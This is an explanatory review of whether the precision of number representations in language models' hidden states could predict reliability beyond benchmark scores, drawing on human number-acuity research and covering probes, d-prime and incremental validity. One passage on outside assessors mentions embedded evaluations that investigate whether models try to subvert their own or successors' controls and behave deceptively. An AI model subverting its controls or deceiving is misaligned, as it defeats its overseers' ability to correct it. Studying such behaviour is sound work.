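# Measuring AI capability by the precision of internal representations

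## What representational precision is and why it might add to test scores

Representational precision measures how small a difference in a quantity an observer could detect from an AI model's internal activity alone. The idea comes from research on number sense in people and animals. Psychologists measure how close two quantities can get before a person confuses them, and neuroscientists look for the brain activity that produces this limit. Developers, by contrast, mostly rate language models by the share of test questions the models answer correctly.

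Two models can earn the same score and still differ in precision. Suppose both take a test on which of two crates holds more apples, and every question uses an easy pair such as 20 and 80. Both models get everything right. Now suppose an observer estimates the number of apples from each model's internal activity, across many sentences. The estimates centre on the true number for both models, but their standard deviation is 0.5 for the first and 4 for the second. If the estimates follow a bell curve, an observer trying to tell 48 apples from 50 from a single estimate would be right about 98% of the time with the first model and 60% with the second. The observer would almost never confuse 20 with 80 using either model, which is why the test shows no difference.

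The blurred model may fail once the numbers get closer, or it may avoid this by comparing the digits of "48" and "50" one at a time, without using the blurred quantity. Experiments would have to test whether precision predicts a model's reliability better than its accuracy does.

### Tokens, layers, hidden states and probes

A language model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each one into a list of numbers. The lists then pass through processing stages called layers, and a large model has dozens of them. Each layer revises every token's list, drawing on the lists for other tokens. The list for one token at one layer is called a hidden state, and it usually has thousands of entries. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's hidden state into probabilities for the next token.

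A model represents 48 in more than one place. In the sentence "The crate holds 48 apples", the token "48" has one hidden state at layer 5 and another at layer 20, and the hidden states for "apples" may also encode the number. Anyone who reports a precision therefore has to say which layer and token they measured.

To read a number out of hidden states, researchers train a small model called a probe. The simplest kind multiplies each entry of the hidden state by a weight, then adds up the results and a constant. Researchers fit the weights on some sentences and check them on others. If the probe succeeds, the hidden states contain the number in a form that this probe can extract. However, the model being studied may never use that information, and a more flexible probe might have found more.

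Measuring precision also requires a source of noise. A neuron responds a little differently each time an animal sees the same picture, whereas a language model that reads the same text twice produces practically the same hidden states. Without noise, any two hidden states that differ at all would be perfectly distinguishable, and every model would have unlimited precision. Researchers therefore have to add variation themselves, for instance by placing the same number in many different sentences or by adding random values to the hidden states, and a precision figure means little unless they report which source of variation they used.

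Several established tools build on these ideas. The Weber fraction is the smallest detectable difference between quantities, relative to their size. A tuning curve plots the response of one network unit against the stimulus value. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares whole patterns of distances among hidden states, called their representational geometry.

### Why test scores are an uncertain guide

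SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from public software projects. A model receives a description of a problem, changes the code, and passes if the new code passes tests that the model never sees. OpenAI published the set in August 2024 but has stopped reporting scores on it. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains the decision. Experienced engineers reviewed 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently over 64 runs, and found that 59.4% had flaws serious enough to make them extremely hard or impossible. One test, for example, required a function with a particular name that the description never mentioned. Because about 82 of the 500 problems were flawed in this way, the practical ceiling for a model without inside knowledge was roughly 84%, and the best score was already 80.9%.

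Some models had memorized parts of the benchmark. OpenAI tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and for certain tasks all three could reproduce the original human fix or exact details of the problem statement. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. A score near 80% on this benchmark therefore reflects skill, unfair failures and memorized answers, and nobody can tell from the score how much each contributed.

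Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle games without stated rules or goals, can depend heavily on the harness, the software that connects the model to the game. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The "provider adapter" also keeps the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard harness and 100% with the adapter. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, describes both harnesses and reports scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for the earlier GPT-6 Astra. Even with its reasoning effort set to "none", that model scored 96.7% through the adapter, far above its best result in the standard harness.

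The harness can change the ranking too. Faisal ranks Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first in the standard harness, at 81.2%, but in ARC Prize's overall results table GPT-6.2 is ahead, with 100% to Fable 5.2's 97.72%.

It is easy to forget how much a score can depend on the harness. When GPT-6 Astra came out, many outlets compared its 99.9% with the 7.8% of an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The technology site TNW, which had printed the comparison itself, later pointed out in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that Astra's figure came from the adapter and Sol's from the standard harness. OpenAI had already reported, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), that retaining reasoning and condensing conversations tripled GPT-5.6's scores.

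The scores still have value despite these problems. ARC Prize treats its two harnesses as measuring different things, which seems right, and it now labels and publishes both results. A measurement on hidden states would avoid badly written grading tests, and leaked benchmark answers could not affect it directly. But it would also depend on its setup, because a poor choice of prompt, layer or probe can create an apparent difference between models or hide a real one.

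### Behavioural reliability

To be worth measuring, precision should help forecast something people care about. The candidate here is behavioural reliability, meaning how well correct behaviour holds up under rewording, new data or repeated trials. There are several ways to score reliability, and they can give conflicting results.

One is accuracy on new data. Researchers call test data in-distribution when they resemble the training data, and out-of-distribution when they differ in some stated way. For example, researchers might test a model that learned to compare numbers up to 100 on numbers in the thousands, and measure how much its accuracy falls.

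Another measure is agreement across paraphrases. The tester asks each question in several wordings and counts how often the answer stays the same. A model can be consistently wrong, so it is safer to count the questions it gets right in every wording. Wording can have a very large effect. *The Illusion of Replacement* (Rezaee, 2026), a review of language models applied to structured data, describes an experiment by Fatemi and colleagues on graphs, meaning networks of points and links. They kept the graph, task and model fixed and changed only how they wrote the graph as text. Accuracy moved by 4.8 to 61.8 percentage points, depending on the task. The tester can also repeat each question many times in the same wording and count the questions the model solves every time.

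Worst-case accuracy is stricter than average accuracy. The tester groups the questions by topic or wording and reports the lowest group score. Two models can both average 90% over ten equally large topics, even if one scores 90% on each topic and the other scores 100% on nine and zero on the tenth. The first model's worst-case accuracy is 90%, and the second's is 0%.

*The Flaw of Averages* (Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi, 2025) examines how common such unevenness is across 19 multiple-choice benchmarks and 36 models. Its measure, Harmony, weights each group of questions by its size and by how close the model's score on that group is to the model's overall average. Harmony is how evenly that weight is spread over the groups, on a scale from 0 to 1. When near-duplicate questions were removed to even out the benchmarks, accuracy changed substantially on low-Harmony benchmarks, such as the medical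 test PubMedQA, but barely changed on high-Harmony ones. Average scores can evidently depend a good deal on which questions a benchmark repeats.

However, harmony can't replace worst-case accuracy. In the ten-topic example, the even model gets a harmony score of 1, but the model that fails completely on one topic still gets about 0.95. Anyone who claims that precision predicts "reliability" therefore has to specify which score it predicts.

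There may be no reason to examine hidden states for failures that someone has already thought to test, because testers can score reliability on those directly. Measuring precision would be more useful where nobody has yet written the paraphrases or collected the new data, because it would reveal a problem inside the model before tests could.

### Three meanings of "independent of benchmark scores"

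Advocates of internal measurements like to call them independent of benchmarks. The phrase can mean at least three things.

Researchers can compute precision without benchmark questions, since they can write their own sentences, for example about apples. This protects the measure from leaked answers, but it does not make it informative. Precision might rise and fall with accuracy from one model to the next, in which case it would add nothing for someone who already knew the accuracy.

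Independence can also mean that the measure has zero correlation with test scores across many models. This kind of independence doesn't show that a measure is informative, even though it sounds stronger, because a random number assigned to each model would have it too.

Finally, it can mean that the measure improves predictions already made from scores. Statisticians call this incremental validity. Suppose that, across a set of models, accuracy correlates with reliability at *a*, precision correlates with reliability at *p*, and accuracy and precision correlate with each other at *c*. Adding precision to a linear prediction from accuracy then raises the explained share of the variation in reliability by

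(*p* − *ac*)² / (1 − *c*²).

Suppose *a* and *c* are both 0.8. If *p* is 0.64, precision predicts reliability fairly well by itself but adds nothing to a prediction based on accuracy. If *p* is 0.75, it adds about 3 percentage points. If *p* is only 0.3 but precision is uncorrelated with accuracy, it adds 9. A strong correlation between precision and reliability is therefore poor evidence on its own that precision adds anything. The gain also has to appear in models that weren't used to fit the prediction, because adding any variable, even a meaningless one, tends to improve the fit to the original data.

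Only incremental validity would justify using precision alongside accuracy, meaning that precision must improve on predictions made from accuracy alone. Replacing accuracy with precision would also require that accuracy add little once precision is known. Measuring precision without benchmark questions is convenient, and a low correlation between precision and accuracy leaves more room for improvement, but neither shows that precision improves predictions.

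### The argument that interpretation can be evaluation

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes the general case for looking inside models when rating them. It starts with a contrast like the one in the apple example, between two models that give the same outputs on the usual test data even though one relies on sound computation and the other on brittle shortcuts. Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, could in principle tell them apart. It could then help to repair known faults, expose bad reasoning behind good answers and anticipate failures nobody has seen yet.

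Lee and colleagues require claims about a model's internals to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. A falsifiable claim is one that some experiment could prove wrong. Their standard for reproducibility includes holding up on out-of-distribution inputs. A predictive claim specifies in advance what the model will do in new circumstances.

One of their examples shows why the conditions matter. A model translates "the doctor" into Spanish using the masculine form, and a researcher finds a neuron that drives the choice. If every doctor in the training data is a man and every man is a doctor, then "this neuron detects doctors" and "this neuron detects men" fit the data equally well. Only the first reading implies that the translator is biased, and the researcher can tell the two apart only by using sentences that break the pattern. The same problem arises with numbers. Longer numerals often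 represent larger quantities, so a probe that seems to detect quantity may be detecting the numeral's length.

Lee and colleagues grade four families of current methods against the three conditions and find that none meets them all. Probing does comparatively well, since they call it reproducible and answer "maybe" on the other two conditions. They also discuss predictions from representational geometry, and warn that such an argument is only as predictive as the particular quantity it relies on. They list a few candidate quantities but do not endorse any of them.

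This position paper argues that interpretation could serve as evaluation if it met these standards. It reports no experiment showing that an internal measurement predicts better than accuracy does. Its conditions are still a useful specification for precision, which is a definite quantity. A researcher who finds that a model's hidden states for 48 and 50 are poorly separated can run two tests that the measurement could fail: whether the model confuses those numbers in unfamiliar wordings, as predicted, and whether the ranking of models stays the same with different sentences and a different probe.

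### Who can make the measurement

Measuring representational precision requires access to a model's hidden states. Anyone with enough hardware can run an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the numbers that training produced, and record its hidden states. The companies behind the leading closed models sell access only to outputs, so an outsider needs an agreement with the company.

Such agreements now exist in some form. In October 2026 Anthropic announced, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that six staff of the nonprofit evaluator METR had employee-like access. That could well include access to hidden states, though the phrase alone doesn't establish that. A month later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as outside assessors. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access,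 but according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the pilot appears much more restrictive. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but also thought the arrangement fell short of the promise.

The assessors' announcements describe narrow assignments. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan for six people to spend four months inside OpenAI, under "scoped rules of access", investigating whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' controls. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site reviewing the company's internal tests for behaviours such as deception. Neither assignment, as described, depends on recording hidden states. Goodfire, an interpretability company,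 seems the most likely of the four to work with hidden states, but it could measure number precision only if the agreed scope allowed it.

Outsiders can study reliability much more easily than precision, because testing a model with paraphrases, repeated trials and new questions requires only its answers, which any paying customer can collect. For now, outsiders who want to compare the two in the same model will mostly have to use open-weight models.

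## Measuring number acuity from behaviour

Psychologists can measure how precisely a person represents number without examining the brain. They show the person two sets of dots, ask which has more, and estimate the precision from the errors. They have argued for years about whether this precision predicts success in school mathematics. That debate is the closest precedent for using precision to predict the reliability of AI models, and the same problems could easily recur there.

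### The dot-comparison task and the Weber fraction

The dots usually stay on screen for about a second or less, so that people don't have time to count them. Success then depends mainly on the ratio between the two numbers. People easily tell 10 dots from 20 but struggle with 110 and 120, although the difference is 10 in both cases. The usual explanation is an approximate number system, a mental system that estimates quantities, with larger errors for larger quantities.

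Inglis and Gilmore (2014), in *Indexing the Approximate Number System*, set out the standard model. A person who sees *n* dots forms an estimate drawn from a bell curve with mean *n* and standard deviation *wn*, and then picks the set with the higher estimate. The constant *w* is the person's Weber fraction. Someone with a *w* of 0.15, for example, perceives 20 dots with a standard deviation of 3. The difference between two such estimates has a standard deviation of *w*√(*n*₁² + *n*₂²), so the chance of a correct answer is

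P(correct) = Φ(|*n*₁ − *n*₂| / (*w*√(*n*₁² + *n*₂²))),

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. Psychologists call a formula that links the stimulus to the rate of correct answers a psychometric function.

For 16 dots against 20, √(16² + 20²) is about 25.6, so a person with a *w* of 0.15 scores Φ(4 / 3.84), or 85% correct. A person with a *w* of 0.25 scores Φ(4 / 6.40), or 73%. Each would score the same on 160 dots against 200, because the ratio is the same. In practice, researchers estimate *w* by collecting a person's answers to many pairs and finding the value that makes those answers most probable.

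In its older sense, the Weber fraction is the smallest relative difference a person can detect, and its value depends on the success rate the researcher chooses, such as 75% correct. In the standard model, a person with a *w* of 0.15 reaches 75% when one number is about 15% larger than the other, and a person with a *w* of 0.25 needs a difference of about 27%. These thresholds are close enough to *w* that the two are easily confused. But the 75% level is a convention, and requiring 90% would raise the first person's threshold to 32% without any change in the person. Researchers can also read a threshold off the data without assuming anything about bell curves, whereas a fitted *w* means little unless the model roughly fits.

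### Number acuity and school mathematics

In 2008 Halberda, Mazzocco and Feigenson reported a link between *w* and school mathematics. According to *A Two-Minute Paper-and-Pencil Test of Symbolic and Nonsymbolic Numerical Magnitude Processing*, which summarizes their study, 64 fourteen-year-olds compared blue and yellow dots that appeared for 200 milliseconds. Their *w* correlated with their mathematics scores on standardized tests they had taken every year from kindergarten to grade six. Castronovo and Göbel (2012), in *Impact of High Mathematics Education on the Number Sense*, point out that the children took the mathematics tests years before the dot test, so the study doesn't show that acuity predicts later achievement.

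Later results were mixed. Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, find a correlation between acuity and mathematics, but *Using Hierarchical Linear Models to Examine Approximate Number System Acuity* describes it as low or moderate overall and cites many studies with null or mixed results. Castronovo and Göbel found no clear evidence of the correlation in adults. It also may not be specific to number. Tibber, Manasseh and colleagues (2013), in *Sensitivity to numerosity is not a unique visuospatial psychophysical predictor*, tested more than 300 people and found that skill at judging orientation predicted mathematics scores too.

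Much of the dispute is about the dot pictures used in the tests. If all the dots are the same size, the set with more dots also covers more area, so a person could succeed by judging area. If the dots in the larger set are shrunk until the areas match, a person could succeed by picking the set with smaller dots. *Methodological aspects to be considered when measuring the approximate number system (ANS)* (Dietrich, Huber and Nuerk, 2015) lists five such visual properties, including total area and density, and notes that no design can control all of them at once.

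A common compromise uses equal numbers of two kinds of pair. In one kind, the set with more dots has bigger dots and covers more area. In the other, the set with more dots has smaller dots and covers less area, so anyone who always picks the larger area scores 50% overall.

This control may have produced the correlation between number acuity and mathematics scores that researchers were studying. In *Individual Differences in Inhibitory Control, Not Non-Verbal Number Acuity*, Gilmore, Attridge and colleagues (2013) gave 128 pairs to 80 children aged 4 to 11. The children averaged 82% when dot size agreed with number and 51% when it conflicted. Accuracy correlated with mathematics scores at 0.55 on the conflicting pairs but only 0.03 on the agreeing pairs. Gilmore and colleagues suggest that the conflicting pairs test inhibitory control, the ability to suppress a tempting response, which also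 helps with mathematics.

Those two correlations exaggerate the contrast somewhat. Scores on the agreeing pairs varied only about half as much, which tends to weaken a correlation, and raw mathematics scores across such a wide age range must partly reflect age. The second experiment is more convincing. It tested 71 children aged about 8 to 10 and measured inhibition separately, by asking them to say "circle" when they saw a square and "square" when they saw a circle. By itself, *w* explained 12% of the variation in mathematics scores. Adding *w* to a prediction from the inhibition scores explained only 2 percentage points more, which was not statistically significant, while adding the inhibition scores to a prediction from *w* explained 16 points more. *w* therefore did not meet the standard of incremental validity, which precision also has to meet in AI models.

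Inglis and Gilmore also criticise *w* itself and recommend using accuracy instead. They gave adults and children the same 80 pairs four times, twice in one session and twice a week later, and analysed the 84 participants who beat chance every time. Dietrich and colleagues report that the test-retest reliability of *w*, meaning the correlation between scores a week apart, was 0.41 in children and 0.60 in adults. Accuracy was slightly more reliable, at 0.47 and 0.65. *w* also grows without limit as accuracy falls towards 50%, so its distribution is skewed and a few weak performers can distort a correlation.

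*Comparing Numerical Comparison Tasks* (Guillaume and Van Rinsveld, 2018) reaches a similar conclusion from a meta-analysis. In the 11 reports that gave a figure, *w* and accuracy correlated at 0.97 on average, so *w* added almost nothing to the simpler score. The typical *w* of young adults ranged from 0.09 to 0.61 across samples. Samples tested with Panamath, a widely used program, averaged 0.18, whereas those tested with software that controls several visual properties at once averaged 0.29. That gap is larger than the one between the two people in the worked example, and is probably due more to the pictures used than to differences in people's acuity.

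Defenders of the measure have some good replies. Guillaume and Van Rinsveld themselves found that studies using Panamath agreed fairly well with one another, so *w* may be usable as long as everyone uses the same pictures. Clayton, Gilmore and Inglis, in *Dot comparison stimuli are not all alike*, tested 51 adults on pictures from two standard programs and found no significant correlation between their accuracy on the two sets. DeWind and Brannon (2016), in *Significant Inter-Test Reliability across Approximate Number System Assessments*, reanalysed the data with a model that separates the effects of ratio and visual features, and the two versions of the test then correlated significantly. More trials can also help. These replies support the measurement more than its link to mathematics, since none of them addresses the result on inhibition.

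One of the objections applies less to AI models. Researchers calculate a person's *w* from the same answers as the person's accuracy, so *w* adds little information beyond accuracy. Precision measured from a model's hidden states uses different data from its test score, so it could in principle add new information.

### How measurement error weakens a correlation

A noisy measurement can hide a real relationship. If the errors in two measurements are independent of each other,

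observed correlation = true correlation × √(*R*₁*R*₂),

where *R*₁ and *R*₂ are the test-retest reliabilities of the two measurements. (They describe how repeatable a measurement is, which is different from the behavioural reliability of a model.) Suppose that acuity and mathematics truly correlate at 0.5 in children, and that the mathematics test has a test-retest reliability of 0.9. With the figure of 0.41 for *w*, researchers would observe a correlation of only 0.5 × √(0.41 × 0.9), or about 0.30. So the low published correlations are compatible with a stronger true one, though they don't prove that it exists.

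Measurement error also affects incremental validity. In the earlier example, where precision correlated with behavioural reliability at 0.75, precision added about 3 percentage points to a prediction from accuracy. If precision has a test-retest reliability of 0.41 and the other two measurements are perfect, the gain drops below 1 point.

Errors in the accuracy score have the opposite effect, so a short or noisy benchmark can make a useless precision measure look useful. When the correlation was 0.64, precision added nothing. But if the accuracy score has a test-retest reliability of 0.8, precision appears to add about 3 points, only because it makes up for some of the error in that score. Anyone comparing precision with accuracy should repeat both measurements and report how well the repeats agree.

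### Comparison tests in language models

The first number tests of language models looked for patterns seen in people. People compare two numbers faster and more accurately when the numbers are further apart (the distance effect) and, for a given distance, when the numbers are small (the size effect). The ratio effect combines the two.

*Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models* (2023) tested GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, using its confidence in place of response time. GPT-3 showed a distance effect when comparing the sizes of animals but not when comparing the order of months or letters. When comparing two numbers directly, it was too certain of the right answer for any effect to show. In *Numeric Magnitude Comparison Effects in Large Language Models* (2023), Shah, Marupudi and colleagues compared models' internal representations of different number words and digits. Assuming that people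 respond more slowly to pairs with more similar representations, they found all three effects in models with different designs.

More recent models still show such effects, though not always. *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks* (2026) includes a test that drew on what models had learned in training. Accuracy was higher for items six steps apart than for neighbours in 82 of 110 combinations of a model and a dimension. When the models had to learn from the prompt instead, 15 of 22 were less accurate for items six steps apart than for neighbours.

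A distance or ratio effect is weak evidence of precision. Neither a perfect model nor one that guesses shows the effect, because each is equally accurate on every pair of numbers. The size of the ratio effect is also very unstable in people. When it is calculated from accuracy, Dietrich and colleagues report correlations between sessions one week apart of −0.13 for children and 0.27 for adults.

Fitting *w* to all of a model's answers isn't automatically better, because the fit can count errors with other causes as imprecision. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) reports that the accuracy of Llama, an open-weight model from Meta, rose from 75.2% for quantities in a ratio of 1.05 to 89.2% for a ratio of 3. Under the psychometric function, a *w* of about 0.05 would give 75% accuracy at a ratio of 1.05 but almost no errors at a ratio of 3. Some of Llama's errors must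 therefore have a cause other than imprecision.

One possible cause is a preference for one answer position. Mistral, another open-weight model in the same study, scored exactly 50.0% on questions such as whether 47 or 83 is larger, because it chose by position. Its hidden states nevertheless arranged the numbers much as Llama's did. Testers can detect this bias by asking each question twice, with the answers swapped the second time, and counting the pair as correct only if the model is right both times. Randomizing the answer order stops the bias from raising the score but does not remove the bias.

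Written numbers also contain cues to their size that dots do not. A model could choose 102 over 98 because 102 has more digits, or 54 over 48 because 5 is more than 4. Testers can use numbers of equal length and include pairs such as 52 and 58, which differ by the same amount as 48 and 54 but share a first digit. If a model does much worse on these pairs, it is probably comparing digits.

Number size also matters when testers measure reliability under rewording. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) re-examines GSM-Symbolic, a test that rewrites school mathematics problems with new details. The rewritten problems contained larger numbers than the originals, and the share of numbers below a given size differed by up to 12 percentage points between the two sets. A fall in accuracy could therefore come from harder arithmetic rather than the new wording.

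### Counting tests

In counting tests, the model has to produce the number itself instead of choosing between two options. In *Sequential Enumeration in Large Language Models*, Hou, Zorzi and Testolin (2025) asked models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and Alibaba either to count the letters or words in a list or to write a list of a given length, from 10 to 100. Each word was a single token, so tokenization could not distort the count. They told the models to keep a visible tally, to count only "in your mind", or not to count at all, and in a fourth condition gave no instructions about counting.

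Some models counted well when told to keep a tally, especially when they wrote the list themselves. Without that instruction, none counted systematically. Their errors grew with the target number, and the OpenAI and Google models usually stayed close to it. This pattern looks more like estimation than counting.

Models that accept images can take tests much closer to the human one. In *Quantification and Object Perception in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Montero, Moskvina and colleagues (2025) asked 240 people and five models to estimate what proportion of 100 shapes were black squares. They kept the shapes the same size and shuffled the answer options. Models trained to reason at length came fairly close to people, while the others tended to underestimate when most of the shapes were squares.

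Jia, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Give the Model a Finger*, had nine models count black discs. They placed the discs in grids, at random or in clusters, and made separate sets with touching discs and very small discs, which helps separate the effect of number from the effects of density and size. Their main measure is the largest number of discs up to which a curve fitted to the results stays at or above 80% exact answers. It was 3 for Grok 4.20, 7 for GPT-5 mini, 20 for Claude Sonnet 5, and 150 for both Gemini 3.7 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

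An ordinary accuracy score can miss such differences. On photographs of 2 to 10 objects, Grok 4.20 and Claude Sonnet 5 both scored 74.4%, although their counting ranges were 3 and 20. The example isn't conclusive, because the uncertainty intervals for those ranges (3 to 20 and 6 to 50) overlap. Jia and colleagues tested each model on only 50 disc pictures.

### Stable Counting Capacity

*Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability* (Dai and Fan, May 2026) introduced a text-only version called Stable Counting Capacity. The model receives a string such as "a, a, a, a" and must output the number of items. The task requires no knowledge, and testers can generate new strings at any time, so leaked answers are not a concern.

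The test begins with 16 strings of about 32 items. If the model's average error is below 5% of that length, it moves on to longer strings. Once the model fails, the test searches for its limit between the longest length it passed and the shortest it failed. All 126 model variants lost count at lengths far below the amount of text they could accept.

The 5% rule allows small miscounts, so the method did not strictly measure exact counting. In a revised version of the paper, *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan (2026) instead ask for one count at every length, starting from a single item, and mark an answer right only if it is exact. They then find the length that best separates the counts the model mostly gets right from those it mostly gets wrong. This "counting capacity" had a median of 50 items across 205 models and a maximum of 627. Across 77 models, the median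 change from turning on reasoning was zero, even though the typical model used 224 times as many tokens.

Counting capacity seems to reflect the point at which a procedure breaks down, so it is weak evidence of a model's Weber fraction, or how finely it distinguishes nearby quantities. Dai and Fan found that accuracy typically fell from above 80% to below 20% over a stretch only a tenth as long as the capacity, or about 5 items for a capacity of 50. The decline would be much slower if the model estimated the length with an error proportional to it, as the model of human estimation assumes, and rounded to the nearest whole number. A capacity of 50 would then imply a *w* of about 0.015, and accuracy would fall from 80% at 26 items to 20% at 133. The wrong answers also suggest a failed procedure, since many were round numbers and some were off by exactly 100.

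The measure is fairly repeatable. When Dai and Fan rescanned the region around the limit five times in nine models, the results had a standard deviation of 0.7% to 6% of the capacity, although full scans sometimes differed by 20% to 30%. Changing the symbols can affect the result much more than repeating the scan. Claude Sonnet 5 counted 89 letters separated by commas but only 19 separated by section signs (§).

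Across 16 models and 11 ways of writing the string, differences between models accounted for 77% of the variation in capacity (on a logarithmic scale) and the choice of symbols for 6%. Among six open-weight models with more similar capacities, differences between models accounted for 39% and the choice of symbols for 30%. Outsiders who compare precision with behaviour mostly depend on open-weight models, so they will need to test several kinds of string to rank those models with any confidence.

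Dai and Fan also tested whether counting capacity adds information beyond ordinary test scores about METR's time horizon, an estimate of how long a task a model can complete. Across 24 models, counting capacity correlated with the time horizon at 0.74 after controlling for a general index built from many benchmarks. They found this result by screening 66 benchmarks, and it held after they corrected for the screening. When they predicted time horizons for models from companies left out of the fit, adding counting capacity raised the explained variation from 81% to 90%. But resampling the models gave an estimated gain of 6 percentage points, with an interval from −24 to 30, so with this few models it is unclear whether counting capacity improves prediction.

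A wrong count also doesn't show whether the model lost the number or failed to report it. Dai and Fan trained probes on six open-weight models and applied them to strings just beyond each model's capacity. At the earliest layer they tested, the probe's estimate still rose with the true count, though more slowly than it did within capacity. At the last layer, the estimate fell as the true count rose.

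## Estimating precision from hidden states

A researcher can measure how precisely hidden states represent numbers by comparing the distance between the states for two numbers with how much the states for a single number vary.

### The procedure

Suppose a researcher wants to know how well a model separates 48 from 50, among other pairs.

1. Choose the values. The pairs should cover several ratios and sizes, and both numerals in a pair should have the same number of digits and tokens, so that length can't stand in for quantity.
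2. Put every value into the same large set of contexts. Most language models read from left to right, so the hidden state for "48" depends only on the text up to that point. The contexts therefore have to differ before the number, because changing the end of the sentence would have no effect.
3. Run the model on each sentence and record the hidden state at a layer and token chosen in advance, such as the last token of the numeral.
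4. Average the states for each value. The difference between two averages is a list of numbers called Δμ. Then subtract each value's average from its own states and calculate the covariance matrix Σ of the remainders, a table of how much each entry varies and how the entries vary together.
5. Combine Δμ and Σ into d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), the distance between the averages in units of standard deviation.

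*Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* follows the first three steps with 26 values from 1 to 1,000 and five carrier sentences, such as "The number 50 is a quantity". Llama's tokenizer encoded 25 of the values as single tokens, but Mistral's split all 26 into several, so the study used the hidden state at each value's last token. It averaged these states over the five sentences, which makes sense for mapping the distances between numbers but removes the variation needed to calculate d′.

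### Calculating d′

The simplest version of d′ uses one direction through the hidden states, meaning one set of weights that turns each state into a single number. If the results for the two values have averages *m*₁ and *m*₂ and a common standard deviation *s*, then

d′ = |*m*₁ − *m*₂| / *s*.

In the apple example at the start, the estimates for 48 and 50 were 2 apart. The d′ was therefore 4 for the model with a standard deviation of 0.5 and 0.5 for the model with a standard deviation of 4.

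The success rate for a given d′ depends on the task. An observer who sees one state and must say which of two values produced it is right with probability Φ(d′/2), assuming Gaussian noise and equally common values. In a two-choice task, the observer sees one state for each value and says which came from the larger value. The second state raises the probability of being right to Φ(d′/√2).

Now suppose that a model places each number at its natural logarithm, with a standard deviation σ of 0.15. For 16 and 20,

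d′ = (ln 20 − ln 16) / 0.15 = 0.223 / 0.15 ≈ 1.49,

and Φ(1.49/√2) is about 85% correct. A person with a Weber fraction of 0.15 scored the same on 16 dots against 20, so for small values σ plays much the same role as *w*. Only the ratio matters here too, because the difference between two logarithms depends on nothing else. For 48 and 50, d′ is only 0.27 and the observer would be right 58% of the time.

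A single direction may miss information that other entries hold. The multivariate form uses them all:

d′² = Δμᵀ Σ⁻¹ Δμ.

This is the square of the highest d′ that any set of weights could achieve. Σ⁻¹, the inverse of the covariance matrix, reduces the contribution of directions in which the states vary a lot and accounts for entries that vary together.

Suppose two entries both rise by 1 from one value to the other, and each has a standard deviation of 1. If their noise is independent, d′ is √2, or 1.41. If the noise has a correlation of 0.5, d′ falls to 1.15, because the second entry partly repeats the errors of the first. But if one entry rises by 1 while the other falls by 1, the same correlation raises d′ to 2, because subtracting one entry from the other cancels some of the noise. *Neuronal Correlations in MT and MST Impair Population Decoding of Opposite Directions* reports that, in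 recordings from the visual cortex of monkeys, decoders that learned the correlations did better than those that ignored them.

### When dimensions outnumber samples

Llama's hidden states have 4,096 entries. If a researcher puts each of 26 values in five sentences, she gets 130 hidden states, and subtracting each value's average from its five states leaves at most 104 independent deviations from which to estimate Σ. The estimate therefore has zero variance in at least 3,992 directions, so it has no inverse. Taken literally, it implies that any difference in those directions, however small, could be detected without error.

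The problem is smaller, but still present, when there are more samples than dimensions. Suppose that two values produce the same distribution of states, so the true d′ is zero, and a researcher records 100 states for each value in 100 dimensions. Random errors in the two averages would give an expected d′² of 2 even if the researcher knew Σ. Estimating Σ from the same 200 states roughly doubles that, because inverting the estimate gives too much weight to directions whose variance happens to be underestimated. The researcher would typically estimate d′ to be about 2 instead of 0, which corresponds to 92% correct in the two-choice task.

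The usual remedy is to regularise Σ. One method, called shrinkage, mixes the estimated matrix *S* with a matrix *I* that treats all directions alike:

Σ̂ = (1 − λ)*S* + λ*vI*,

where *v* is the average variance of an entry and λ lies between 0 and 1. A small λ leaves much of the exaggeration in place, while a λ near 1 discards what the data show about the noise. Researchers need to choose λ by the same rule for every model, or the choice itself could produce a difference between them.

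They should also calculate the weights from one group of sentences and d′ from another, keeping the sign of the difference. The d′ between two indistinguishable values then averages zero. The estimate will tend to be somewhat low because the weights are imperfect, but that seems better than finding precision in pure noise.

Neuroscientists have the same difficulty with large recordings. *Population coding under the scale invariance of high-dimensional noise* (Moosavi, Hindupur and Shimazaki, 2026) corrects separately for errors in estimating the size of the noise, its alignment with the signal, and the signal itself. Their sample was large, with about 2,500 trials per stimulus category in at least one mouse.

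### The source of the noise

Rerunning a language model on the same text produces almost no variation in its hidden states, so every d′ depends on the variation the researcher introduces. The choice of variation can change which model looks more precise.

Suppose the average states for 48 and 50 are 2 units apart in model A and 1 unit apart in model B. Changing the carrier sentence moves the states along the same line, with a standard deviation of 2 in A and 0.5 in B. If this variation is treated as the noise, d′ is 1 for A and 2 for B. If the researcher instead keeps the sentence fixed and adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the states of both models, d′ is 2 for A and 1 for B. Without any change to either model, A's score in the two-choice task rises from 76% to 92%, and B's falls from 92% to 76%.

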